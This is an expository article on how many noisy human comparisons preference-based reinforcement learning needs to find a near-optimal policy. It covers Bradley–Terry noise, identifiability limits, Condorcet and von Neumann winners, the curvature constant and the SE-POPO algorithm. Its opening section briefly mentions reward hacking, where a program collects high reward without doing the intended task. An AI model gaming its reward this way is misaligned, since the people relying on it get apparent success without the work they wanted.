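# How many noisy human comparisons are needed to identify a near-optimal policy

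## The problem, the comparison oracle and what is counted

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries out actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learner instead relies on a person who compares two courses of behaviour and picks the one they think is better, sometimes wrongly. Theorists study how many of these comparisons the learner needs to find behaviour close to the best possible, and how much trial and error in the environment it needs as well.

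People work this way mainly because good reward functions are hard to write. A hand-written one often leaves room for what Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe as reward hacking, where the program collects a high reward without doing the intended task. Comparing two attempts takes no skill in reward design. It does give the learner less to go on. Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences, as Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out, so a preference arguably contains less information than a reward. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more common name today.)

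### Episodes, policies and value

Most of the theorems share one model of the environment, the episodic Markov decision process. It has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. At each step the learner observes the current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. After H steps the episode ends and a new one begins. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) covers the tabular case, in which S and A are finite and the learner can keep a separate entry for every state and action.

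Take a robot that carries a cup of coffee from a kitchen to a desk in H = 2 steps. There are three states: the kitchen, the hall with a full cup, and the hall with a half-empty cup. There are two actions, walk and run. Walking out of the kitchen always keeps the cup full, while running spills half of it with probability 0.3. The robot's owner cares about both speed and coffee, and the rewards look like this:

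| State | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hall, cup full | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hall, cup half empty | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learner never receives these numbers. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, for instance kitchen, run, hall with a full cup, walk. Its total reward is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. If the cup spills, the same two actions earn only 0.4. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state at each step, and its value is its expected total reward:

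V(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

Always walking has value 0.8. Running first and walking afterwards has value 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. This is the optimal policy, by a margin of 0.02.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) loosens parts of the model. It allows policies to depend on the whole history of the episode, and the reward for a trajectory need not be a sum over steps.

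### The comparison oracle

The formal stand-in for the human is the comparison oracle. Given two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, it returns one bit. The bit favours τ₁ with probability

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) ),

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory and σ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. It increases with the difference, and σ(0) = 1/2, so two equally good trajectories produce a coin flip. The usual choice is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The result is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. An equivalent way to write it is

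P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = e^r(τ₁) / ( e^r(τ₁) + e^r(τ₂) ).

In the coffee example, the owner prefers a run without a spill (1.0) to a careful walk (0.8) with probability σ(0.2), about 0.55, and prefers the careful walk to a run with a spill (0.4) with probability σ(0.4), about 0.60. The owner's choices are therefore very noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the rewards determines the amount of noise. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the 55% preference to 88% without changing the ranking of the trajectories.

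The literature uses two kinds of gap. The value gap is a difference in reward, here 0.2. The probability gap is the amount by which the better option's chance of winning exceeds one half, here 0.05. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at zero, so a small value gap produces a probability gap about a quarter as large. The curve flattens as the value gap grows, and many bounds include a curvature constant κ, the largest value of one over the slope, to account for this.

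The definition makes the strong assumptions that each answer is a fresh random draw and that only the difference in reward matters. Wang and colleagues also require both trajectories to be ones the learner has produced, because a person may be unable to judge artificial ones, such as random pixels. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, also allow comparisons of partial trajectories. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, the second trajectory always comes from a fixed reference policy, for example one that somebody has already approved as safe. People can also compare single actions, but Abdelkareem and colleagues consider this demanding when the comparison concerns long-term results, since the person has to know where each action leads. If the answers are not based on an underlying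 reward, "best" needs another definition, such as the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other with probability above one half.

### Two options and a noisy judge

Suppose there are only two options, and the better one wins each comparison with probability 1/2 + Δ. The learner asks the same question m times and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded random quantities can stray from its mean. Applied to the m answers, it gives

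P(the majority is wrong) ≤ e^(−2mΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

With δ = 0.05 and a better option that wins 55% of the time, m is about 600. If the better option wins 70% of the time, 38 comparisons are enough. m scales with 1/Δ² because the share of votes for one option fluctuates by roughly 1/(2√m), and the majority becomes reliable only once this fluctuation is well below Δ. Halving Δ therefore quadruples m. Hoeffding's inequality usually overestimates the number of comparisons needed, and a normal approximation to the same vote puts the real requirement near 270 rather than 600.

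Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small value gap ε produces a probability gap of about ε/4, so the formula becomes m ≈ 8 ln(1/δ)/ε². The following figures use the exact logistic function and δ = 0.05.

| Difference in reward | Better option wins | Comparisons (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 38 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 60,000 |

This is why most theorems on the subject contain the factor 1/ε². For larger problems, this factor is multiplied by others that depend on the number of states, actions and steps.

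### Upper bounds, lower bounds and their notation

The calculation above gives an upper bound because it shows that one particular procedure succeeds with that many comparisons. A lower bound states that every possible procedure needs at least a certain number of comparisons, either on at least one problem of a given kind or on all of them. When the two bounds agree, they settle how many comparisons are needed, up to any factors the notation omits.

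O(f) means at most a constant times f, Ω(f) means at least a constant times f, and Θ(f) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. So the two-option result is O(log(1/δ)/Δ²), and a procedure that needed a thousand times as many comparisons would have the same bound. These bounds show how the number of comparisons grows as the problem gets harder, but they rarely give a number that someone could put in a budget.

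For two options, the bounds match. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) shows that any procedure with failure probability at most δ, for δ below 1/4, needs on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons as the gap Δ shrinks. A procedure that has to work without knowing Δ in advance needs on the order of log log(1/Δ)/Δ² more, for all but a negligible share of gap sizes. Not knowing the gap adds relatively few comparisons because the iterated logarithm grows so slowly. The value of log log(1/Δ) is about 1.1 at Δ = 0.05 and only 2.2 at Δ = 0.0001.

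The 1/ε² dependence also remains when a person ranks all the options at every query. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that the worst-case expected number of queries in this setting is Ω((V/ε²) log(1/δ)), where ε is the smallest difference in utility and V measures the spread of the noise.

### Near-optimal and exactly optimal

An ε-optimal policy is one whose value is within ε of the best possible. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if it outputs such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ after a specified number of episodes. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on classification. A stricter goal is to output the optimal policy itself with probability at least 1 − δ. Both goals are called best policy identification.

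The coffee robot example shows that exact identification can take many more comparisons than finding an ε-optimal policy. With ε = 0.05, always walking is an acceptable answer because its value of 0.80 is within 0.05 of the optimal 0.82. For exact identification, the learner has to tell the two policies apart. If each comparison shows the owner one fresh trajectory from each policy, the optimal policy wins with probability 0.7 × 0.550 + 0.3 × 0.401, or about 0.505. By Hoeffding's formula, the learner then needs about 54,000 comparisons to improve the value by 0.02.

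Under the approximate goal, the user chooses ε, which determines how many comparisons are needed. Under the exact goal, the number depends on a gap that nobody knows beforehand, and if two options tie, a procedure that waits for a clear winner never stops. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) avoids this with a simple routine for two options. The routine stops once the answers are lopsided enough, or at the latest after about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) comparisons, where ε is now a tolerance in probability. For ε = δ = 0.05 the limit is 738, a little above 600 because the routine must also guard against stopping too early by chance. If the true gap is at least ε, the routine returns the better option with probability at least 1 − δ. If the gap is smaller, either answer counts as correct.

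Finding the exact best option can still matter. Ren and colleagues mention elections, where a few votes can change the outcome and a near-winner is of no use. They also note that a learner can run an exact and an approximate method side by side and accept whichever finishes first, which takes advantage of large gaps when they exist.

### Identification and regret

Much of the literature measures something else, regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. If the learner plays policy π_k in episode k, then over K episodes

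Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V* − V(π_k) ],

where V* is the value of the optimal policy. With comparisons the learner plays two policies per round, and Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, charge it the average of the two shortfalls. Some works state the shortfall in probability instead. In *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), for example, each option's loss is the margin by which the best option would beat it.

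Low regret suits a learner that has to perform well while it learns. In identification, only the final output matters, so the learner may run any number of episodes with terrible policies if it learns something from the comparisons. Steier's examples of identification problems include learning a treatment policy from hospital records, which nobody should deploy without a stated level of confidence that it improves on current practice.

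A regret bound nevertheless yields a sample bound by a standard conversion, which Jin and colleagues set out. Run the low-regret algorithm for K episodes, then draw one of the K policies it played, uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of the drawn policy is exactly Regret(K)/K. By Markov's inequality, the probability that its shortfall exceeds ε is at most Regret(K)/(Kε). If the regret is at most √(CK) for some constant C, this probability falls to δ once

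K ≥ C / (ε²δ²),

which is the form in *Beyond No Regret* (2021). More generally, regret of f·K^(1−α) gives a policy with expected shortfall ε after about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes, as *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) records. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) has a version for learners that play pairs of policies and receive comparisons.

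The conversion keeps the 1/ε² dependence but scales poorly with δ. At δ = 0.05, the factor 1/δ² is 400, where a direct analysis would typically have log(1/δ), about 3. The conversion can also fail for bounds that depend on the environment's gaps. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a counterexample with many optimal actions, in which the average regret falls below εδ while the learner still cannot return an answer with the required confidence. Setting K in advance from a gap-dependent bound also requires knowing the gaps, which is unnecessary with a worst-case bound.

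A learner can convert an identification guarantee into a regret bound by finding an ε-optimal policy and then playing it for the rest of the time. Balancing the two phases turns a 1/ε² sample bound into regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps, by the formula of Jin and colleagues, whereas direct methods achieve √T. Steier describes a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of ε-suboptimal episodes for every ε at once and directly implies a good regret bound.

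### Queries and episodes

Query complexity is the number of comparisons the learner asks the human to make. Sample complexity is the number of episodes it runs in the environment, whether or not anyone judges them. The robot can learn from episodes alone that running spills the coffee 30% of the time, but it needs the owner to learn how much the owner minds a spill. Xu and colleagues count the two separately because human answers often cost more than exploration. Wang and colleagues object that if the learner sends every episode to the human, the human's workload grows with the algorithm's sample complexity, and training has to pause for an answer at every iteration.

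Xu and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, and note that earlier results imply lower bounds of Ω(HSA/ε²) steps in the environment and Ω(SA/ε²) comparisons. For ordinary reinforcement learning with visible rewards, Steier gives the settled worst-case rate as Θ̃(SAH³/ε²) episodes. The powers of H differ because the two sources use different conventions. Steier's rate allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, and shrinking the total to at most 1 removes a factor of H². Xu and colleagues also count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so their S includes another factor of H, and they count steps, of which each episode has H. After these adjustments the step counts agree. Almost any two bounds in this literature need the same kind of check before they can be compared.

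### A short history

The version with a single state and a single step is the oldest. According to *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), Yue and colleagues introduced it in 2009 as the dueling bandit problem, motivated by information retrieval. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) already gives the optimal regret for K consistently ordered options over n rounds, which is of order (K/Δ) log n. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published a Bayesian method for learning policies from trajectory preference queries, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined human comparisons with deep neural networks. Novoseller and colleagues later proved a guarantee that rests on convergence in the limit. In 2020 Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time guarantees, which are explicit numbers of steps and comparisons after which their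 algorithm PEPS returns an ε-optimal policy. Pacchiano and colleagues followed in 2021 with regret bounds for rewards that belong to whole trajectories. Meanwhile, Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 used comparison feedback to train language models, and both Wang and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite that use as a reason to study the theory.

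## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the best policy

Some facts about a person's preferences stay hidden however many questions the learner asks. Suppose the learner has unlimited patience and shows the person every pair of trajectories so often that it knows each win probability exactly. If it also knows the link function, it can run the function backwards:

r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) = σ⁻¹( P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) ).

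Comparisons can reveal every difference in reward between trajectories, but not the rewards themselves, because adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory doesn't change the differences and therefore doesn't change the answers.

When all episodes have the same length H, the missing constant doesn't change how policies rank, because adding c to the reward of every step adds cH to the value of every policy. When episodes can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged, but the best policy now avoids the goal forever because each step gives a reward of 1. This may be part of the reason experimenters so often force their tasks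 to a fixed length.

Comparisons also don't determine how a trajectory's reward divides among its steps. In the coffee example, adding 0.1 to both kitchen entries and subtracting 0.1 from every hall entry leaves every total unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that with logistic noise, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the per-step rewards except for shifts of this kind and the rewards of transitions that never occur. Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best in the environment where the learner collected its answers, but the second can matter if somebody reuses the learned reward in an environment where those transitions do occur.

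### A judge who never errs

A noiseless judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, so the link function is a step from 0 to 1 at zero. The coffee robot's problem is unsolvable with such a judge, even though the judge makes no errors.

A second owner minds spills slightly more than the first. In the half-empty hall, this owner values walking at 0.1 and running at 0.05, while the first owner values them at 0.2 and 0.1.

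| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Run without a spill, then walk | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Walk, then walk | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Run with a spill, then walk | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Value of running first | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Value of always walking | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both owners rank all six possible trajectories in the same order, so a noiseless judge gives the same answers for either owner. The robot should run for the first owner and walk for the second, but no algorithm can use those answers to determine which owner the robot serves.

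Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be indeterminate if the slope of the link function has no positive lower bound. Their example compares an even chance of the best and worst outcomes with a guaranteed middling outcome.

Noise solves the problem because how often an owner picks the worse trajectory indicates how much worse it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first owner prefers the careful walk to the spill 59.9% of the time and the second owner 62.2% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 10,600 answers to that question are enough to tell the owners apart with δ = 0.05. A perfect ranking gives only the order of the trajectories, which is not enough to weigh a 70% chance of a small gain against a 30% chance of a larger loss.

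Skalse and colleagues find that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones, but that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a learner can infer a reward difference of 0.4 from a 59.9% preference rate only by assuming that the logistic curve is correct.

In a deterministic environment, a perfect ranking of complete trajectories is enough to find the best policy, since the learner only has to reproduce the top one, but a ranking of fragments may not be enough. Suppose that leaving a building directly carries a penalty of 10, and that a detour takes two steps with a penalty of either 4 each or 6 each. A person who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, but the detour is the better route only if the penalty is 4 per step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*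 constructs cases like this for fragments of any fixed length.

The learner could instead ask people to compare gambles, such as a guaranteed careful walk against a 70% chance of a clean run and a 30% chance of a spill. These comparisons reveal the reward up to scale and a constant, even when the answers contain no noise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the classical version of this result, and Skalse and colleagues extend it to trajectories. The method requires people to reason well about odds.

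People could instead judge decisions rather than outcomes. If they prefer the trajectory whose actions gave up less expected reward, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that their answers determine the optimal policies even without noise. An owner who judged this way would approve of running on the day the coffee spilled, but would have to know already that running had the higher expected reward. The same paper found that this model fitted 1,812 choices by 50 people better than the total-reward model did. But the task was a delivery game without randomness, so the data do not show whether people would excuse bad luck.

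### An unknown link function

Noise is informative only if the learner can interpret it. Wang and colleagues' other impossibility lemma shows that if the learner does not know the link function, the optimal policy can be indeterminate, even when only two link functions are possible.

Their proof uses three outcomes. The person prefers good to middling 70% of the time, middling to bad 80% of the time, and good to bad 90.3% of the time. Both the logistic function and a bent line reproduce all three percentages, each with its own rewards. The bent line is σ(x) = 1/2 + x up to a reward difference of 0.3, with a slope of 0.516 beyond it, and is mirrored for negative differences.

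| Link function | Good | Middling | Bad | 61% good, 39% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Bent line | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

If one action leads to the middling outcome and another to the gamble in the last column, the logistic explanation favours the middling outcome and the bent line favours the gamble. (The printed proof has the two weights the wrong way round, and with those the middling outcome wins under both.)

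The ambiguity is large even though the margins here are tiny. If the link function can be any increasing curve, the three percentages imply only that the step from middling to bad is larger than the step from good to middling. The gamble could then break even at any chance of the good outcome between 50% and 100%. With the logistic function, it breaks even at 62%.

More outcomes can remove the ambiguity. The coffee robot's possible trajectories, for example, include a clean run (1.0), a careful walk (0.8), a walk followed by a run (0.6) and a run with a spill (0.4). The first owner prefers each to the next with the same probability, 55%. Under any strictly increasing link function, equal probabilities imply equal differences in value, so the careful walk is two steps above the spill and the clean run is three. Running first is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 steps on average, so it beats walking under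 every such function.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general version for single-step problems such as choosing a response to a prompt. Suppose two reward functions explain the same answers through different link functions. Then some increasing function m converts reward differences under one into reward differences under the other. Differences add up along a chain of outcomes, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the outcomes are rich enough for this to hold across a whole range of u and v, m must be multiplication by a constant. The two rewards then agree up to scale and a constant for each prompt, which is enough to find the best policy within a set distance of a reference policy. The lemma is therefore a concern for problems with few distinct outcomes, but an unknown link function need not prevent us from identifying the best policy when outcomes are richer.

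*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) compares batches of trajectories and records only which policy wins, so it doesn't need to estimate the link function. It is guaranteed to converge to a policy that small changes barely improve, but that policy may not be optimal. Most other theorems rule out the cases in both lemmas by assuming that the link function is known and that its slope is bounded away from zero, which keeps the curvature constant κ finite.

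### The policy that usually wins

A learner could also ignore rewards and count wins. The natural target is then the Condorcet winner, the policy whose trajectories usually beat those of any other policy. This policy may not have the highest average reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives an example with two actions. The risky action pays D with probability 1/D and 1 − e otherwise, and the safe action always pays 1. With D = 10 and e = 0.1, the risky action pays 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 on average. But it wins only 10% of single comparisons under a noiseless judge, because it pays 0.9 nine times out of ten. The safe action is therefore the Condorcet winner, and a learner that counts wins will choose it and give up nearly half of the available reward.

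A noisier judge can reverse the result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a payment of 0.9 beats a payment of 1 in 47.5% of comparisons, and a payment of 10 almost always wins. The risky action then wins 52.8% of comparisons and becomes the Condorcet winner. If the judge were more discerning, equivalent to multiplying every reward by a little over 2.2, the safe action would win again. The judge's noise can therefore change the Condorcet winner without changing the ranking by average reward.

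A learner that knows the link function can still find the average if it first converts the answers about each pair of trajectories into a difference in reward and then averages the differences. If it pools the votes first and converts the 52.8% afterwards, it estimates the advantage of the risky action at 0.11 instead of 0.81. The risky action also wins when a noiseless judge compares the average rewards of large enough batches, here seven trajectories each.

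### Preferences that go in circles

With three or more policies, there may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose each policy below produces one of its three rewards with equal probability and the judge is noiseless.

| Policy | Possible rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The judge is consistent about outcomes, and the cycle comes entirely from chance. If A's 9 were a 90, A would have by far the highest average but would still lose to C more often than not.

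People's preferences between the outcomes themselves can also form a cycle. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969, in which people's preferences were intransitive. No reward function can represent such preferences, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The best policy therefore can't be defined as the one with the highest expected reward.

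The von Neumann winner is a replacement that always exists. It is a policy, possibly a randomised one, that beats every other policy with probability at least one half. It is also an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each choose a policy and the person's preference decides who wins, and the minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists. Social choice theorists had studied the idea since the 1960s under the name maximal lotteries, and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) used it for learning from comparisons.

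Take a cycle in which A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C beats A with probability 0.8. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the winner plays each option. It has to break even against all three:

- against A: 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.8c = 0.5
- against B: 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.4c = 0.5
- against C: 0.2a + 0.6b + 0.5c = 0.5

The solution is a = 1/6, b = 1/2 and c = 1/3. Any single option would be easier to beat than this mix. For instance, a policy that always played A would lose to C 80% of the time.

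Two simpler rules choose the Copeland winner, which beats the most other options, or the Borda winner, which has the best chance against an opponent drawn at random. Here the Copeland winner is a three-way tie and the Borda winner is C. Adding copies of an option can change both. If the list contained three identical copies of B, the Borda winner would be A, because A does well against B. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* points out that this is a serious defect when the options are policies, since many policies may behave identically. The von Neumann winner would just divide B's probability among the copies. In the preference tables that *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) examined, the von Neumann winner overlapped with the Copeland winner 99.94% of the time and with the Borda winner 77.66% of the time.

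### Learning a von Neumann winner

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, gave regret bounds for preferences that can depend on two whole trajectories through any function in a known class. Their algorithm fits a model of the environment and a model of the preferences. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, then plays the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. As Wang and colleagues note, this always holds if randomised policies are allowed, so the target is the von Neumann winner.

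Regret here is the shortfall in probability against the von Neumann winner. If d_P features describe the transitions linearly and d_T features describe the preferences, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues has regret Õ(d_P√(HK) + d_T√K) over K episodes. Every algorithm has regret Ω(d_P√K + d_T√K) on some problem, so only a factor of √H in the first term is unsettled. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

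When there are cycles, a learner can have low regret by this measure without having found a von Neumann winner. In the example above, the von Neumann winner breaks even against A, so playing A forever incurs no regret, even though C beats A 80% of the time. The algorithm itself is stricter and discards A once it has established with high confidence that C beats it.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which no other policy may beat the output with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. They run two copies of the environment, with one player in each, and the comparison determines who wins. An equilibrium of this game gives a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

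If the preference depends only on the final states, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Each player's rewards shift because its opponent is also learning. After each episode, one player receives the person's answer as its reward, and the other receives the opposite. For S states and A actions, this takes Õ(S²AH³/ε²) episodes and the same number of comparisons, and the computation is efficient. In large state spaces with linear structure in d features, the bound rises to Õ(d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷). When the preference depends on whole trajectories, an adapted version of an algorithm that plans optimistically over all models that fit the data well again achieves a 1/ε² rate, under suitable conditions on the model class.

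### Which "best" to aim for

In a deterministic environment with a consistent judge, the policy with the highest reward is also the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner. The choice among these three definitions of the best policy matters only if outcomes vary or preferences conflict.

Expected reward is a good criterion for a policy that will run many times and whose results add up, like a robot that fetches coffee every day. It requires a common scale for outcomes, and with comparisons of single trajectories that scale comes from the assumed link function. The von Neumann winner doesn't require a scale, so it is a better fit when people's tastes conflict, or for a service whose users each compare two results once. But it may require randomising between policies, which is easy for a search engine and awkward for a hospital that must choose one treatment protocol.

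Win counts also don't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose one policy gets a reward of 1.1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise, while another always gets 1. Under a noiseless judge, the first policy wins 90% of single comparisons, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner of the pair, even though its average reward is −9.01.

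## How feedback noise enters the bounds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trajectory that is 5 units of reward better than another wins 99.33% of comparisons, and one that is 10 units better wins 99.995%. These two cases can be told apart only by how often the person picks the worse trajectory, which is rare in both. The curvature constant κ measures how hard it can be to distinguish such cases. It is by far the largest factor in many theorems, and several recent papers examine whether it is necessary.

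### The curvature constant

The logistic function has slope σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Writing this out and turning it upside down gives

1/σ′(x) = (1 + e^(−x))² / e^(−x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x).

| Difference in reward x | Better option wins | 1/σ′(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

κ is the largest of these values over all the differences that can occur. If the best and worst trajectories are R apart, κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), which grows roughly like e^R. The coffee robot's trajectories range from 0.3 to 1.0, so R is 0.7 and κ is only 4.5. Multiplying every reward by ten makes R equal to 7 and κ about 1,100. In a task that can earn up to 1 at every step, R can be as large as H, and κ is then exponential in the length of the episode.

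Papers measure the reward range in different ways, which makes their exponents hard to compare. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lets rewards run from −S to S, so its κ is about e^(2S). *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) lets the total reward run from 0 to r_max. Its printed formula has 2r_max in the exponents, although its definition gives r_max. For r_max = 5, the printed formula gives about 22,000 and the definition gives about 150.

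### From an error in probability to an error in reward

Suppose a person compares the same two trajectories m times and the better one wins a share p̂ of them. The learner estimates the difference in reward by running the logistic function backwards:

x̂ = ln( p̂ / (1 − p̂) ).

If p̂ is off by a small amount η, then x̂ is off by about η/σ′(x). An error of 0.1 percentage points in p̂ becomes an error of about 0.004 in x̂ when the two trajectories have equal reward, and about 0.15 when their rewards differ by 5.

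The size of η depends on m. The share p̂ has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m), which it reaches when the two options are equal. A proof that uses this maximum for every comparison gives a reward error of κ/(2√m), so it requires about κ²/(4ε²) answers to reduce the error to ε.

This calculation is too pessimistic because answers vary less when they are lopsided. The standard deviation of the observed fraction is √(p(1 − p)/m), and p(1 − p) equals the slope σ′(x). Dividing by the slope gives a reward error of 1/√(m·σ′(x)), which is at most √(κ/m), so about κ/ε² answers are enough for an error of ε. With 1,000 answers about trajectories whose rewards differ by 5, the first calculation gives a typical error of 2.4 and the corrected one gives 0.39.

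The same factor looks different again in a regret bound, which contains the square root of whatever multiplies 1/ε² in the corresponding sample bound.

| What the proof uses | Comparisons | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is as noisy as a coin flip | κ²/ε² | κ√T |
| Lopsided answers have less noise | κ/ε² | √(κT) |
| The learner mostly compares near-equals | 1/ε² | √T |

For whole trajectories, Zhan and colleagues' query bound contains κ²d²/ε², where d is the number of features that describe the reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' regret bound is √(κd³T), up to logarithms. They note that an earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues had κ in its confidence region where √κ is enough. They also note that a finer confidence region, built from the local curvature of the likelihood, has no such factor, but that in earlier work the factor reappeared in the regret bound.

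The calculation above assumes that p̂ is close to p, which can take many comparisons. When two trajectories are 5 units apart, there is about a 51% chance that 100 comparisons will all favour the better one, in which case the formula for x̂ returns infinity. Algorithms avoid this by allowing only rewards within a known range.

### Judging against a weak baseline

Whether κ matters in practice depends heavily on which trajectories the person compares. Suppose two policies each produce a single fixed trajectory, worth 5 and 5.5 units more than a weak baseline's trajectory. If the person compares the two directly, they prefer the better one 62% of the time. By the normal approximation, about 42 comparisons are enough to identify it with 95% confidence.

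Now suppose the person compares each policy only with the baseline. The policies win 99.33% and 99.59% of the time, a difference of 0.26 percentage points. Ordering them correctly with the same confidence takes about 4,200 comparisons per policy. That is 100 times as many as comparing the two policies directly, or 200 times if we count both policies. If the policies were 10 and 10.5 units above the baseline, it would take about 620,000 comparisons per policy.

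No analysis of the same answers can remove the need for these comparisons, but a loose analysis can increase the number required. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how predictable the answers are, gives a requirement of about 435,000 comparisons with the baseline for each policy, when 4,200 would be enough. For the direct duel, it gives 100 instead of 42.

So a learner should avoid weak opponents if it can. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, observe that several algorithms for training language models instead compare a response from the current model with one from the initial model or some other fixed policy. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every comparison and the answers stop being useful.

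### SE-POPO: replacing the opponent

Comparing good policies with each other would solve this, but the learner has none at the start. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), finds them in stages. This is a different group from the Chen, Zhong and colleagues of 2022. Each episode has one step, in which a language model receives a prompt and produces a response. Rewards lie between −R/2 and R/2, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

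SE-POPO runs a subroutine, POPO, about R times. During each run the comparison policy stays fixed. In every round, the current policy and the comparison policy each respond to a random prompt, and the person picks the better response. POPO then chooses the reward function r that maximises

(log-likelihood of all answers so far) + α · (win rate of π_r against the comparison policy, according to r),

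where π_r is the best policy for r, with a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. At the end of the run, a random draw from the policies that POPO has played becomes the next comparison policy. The first comparison policy is the initial model itself.

The second term, the preference-based bonus, favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well, so the learner tries policies that might be good and finds out whether they are. Earlier algorithms based their bonus on the expected reward of π_r instead of its win rate. Since the answers only measure win rates, uncertainty about rewards can be κ times as large as uncertainty about win rates. Using win rates in the bonus avoids the need to convert them to rewards.

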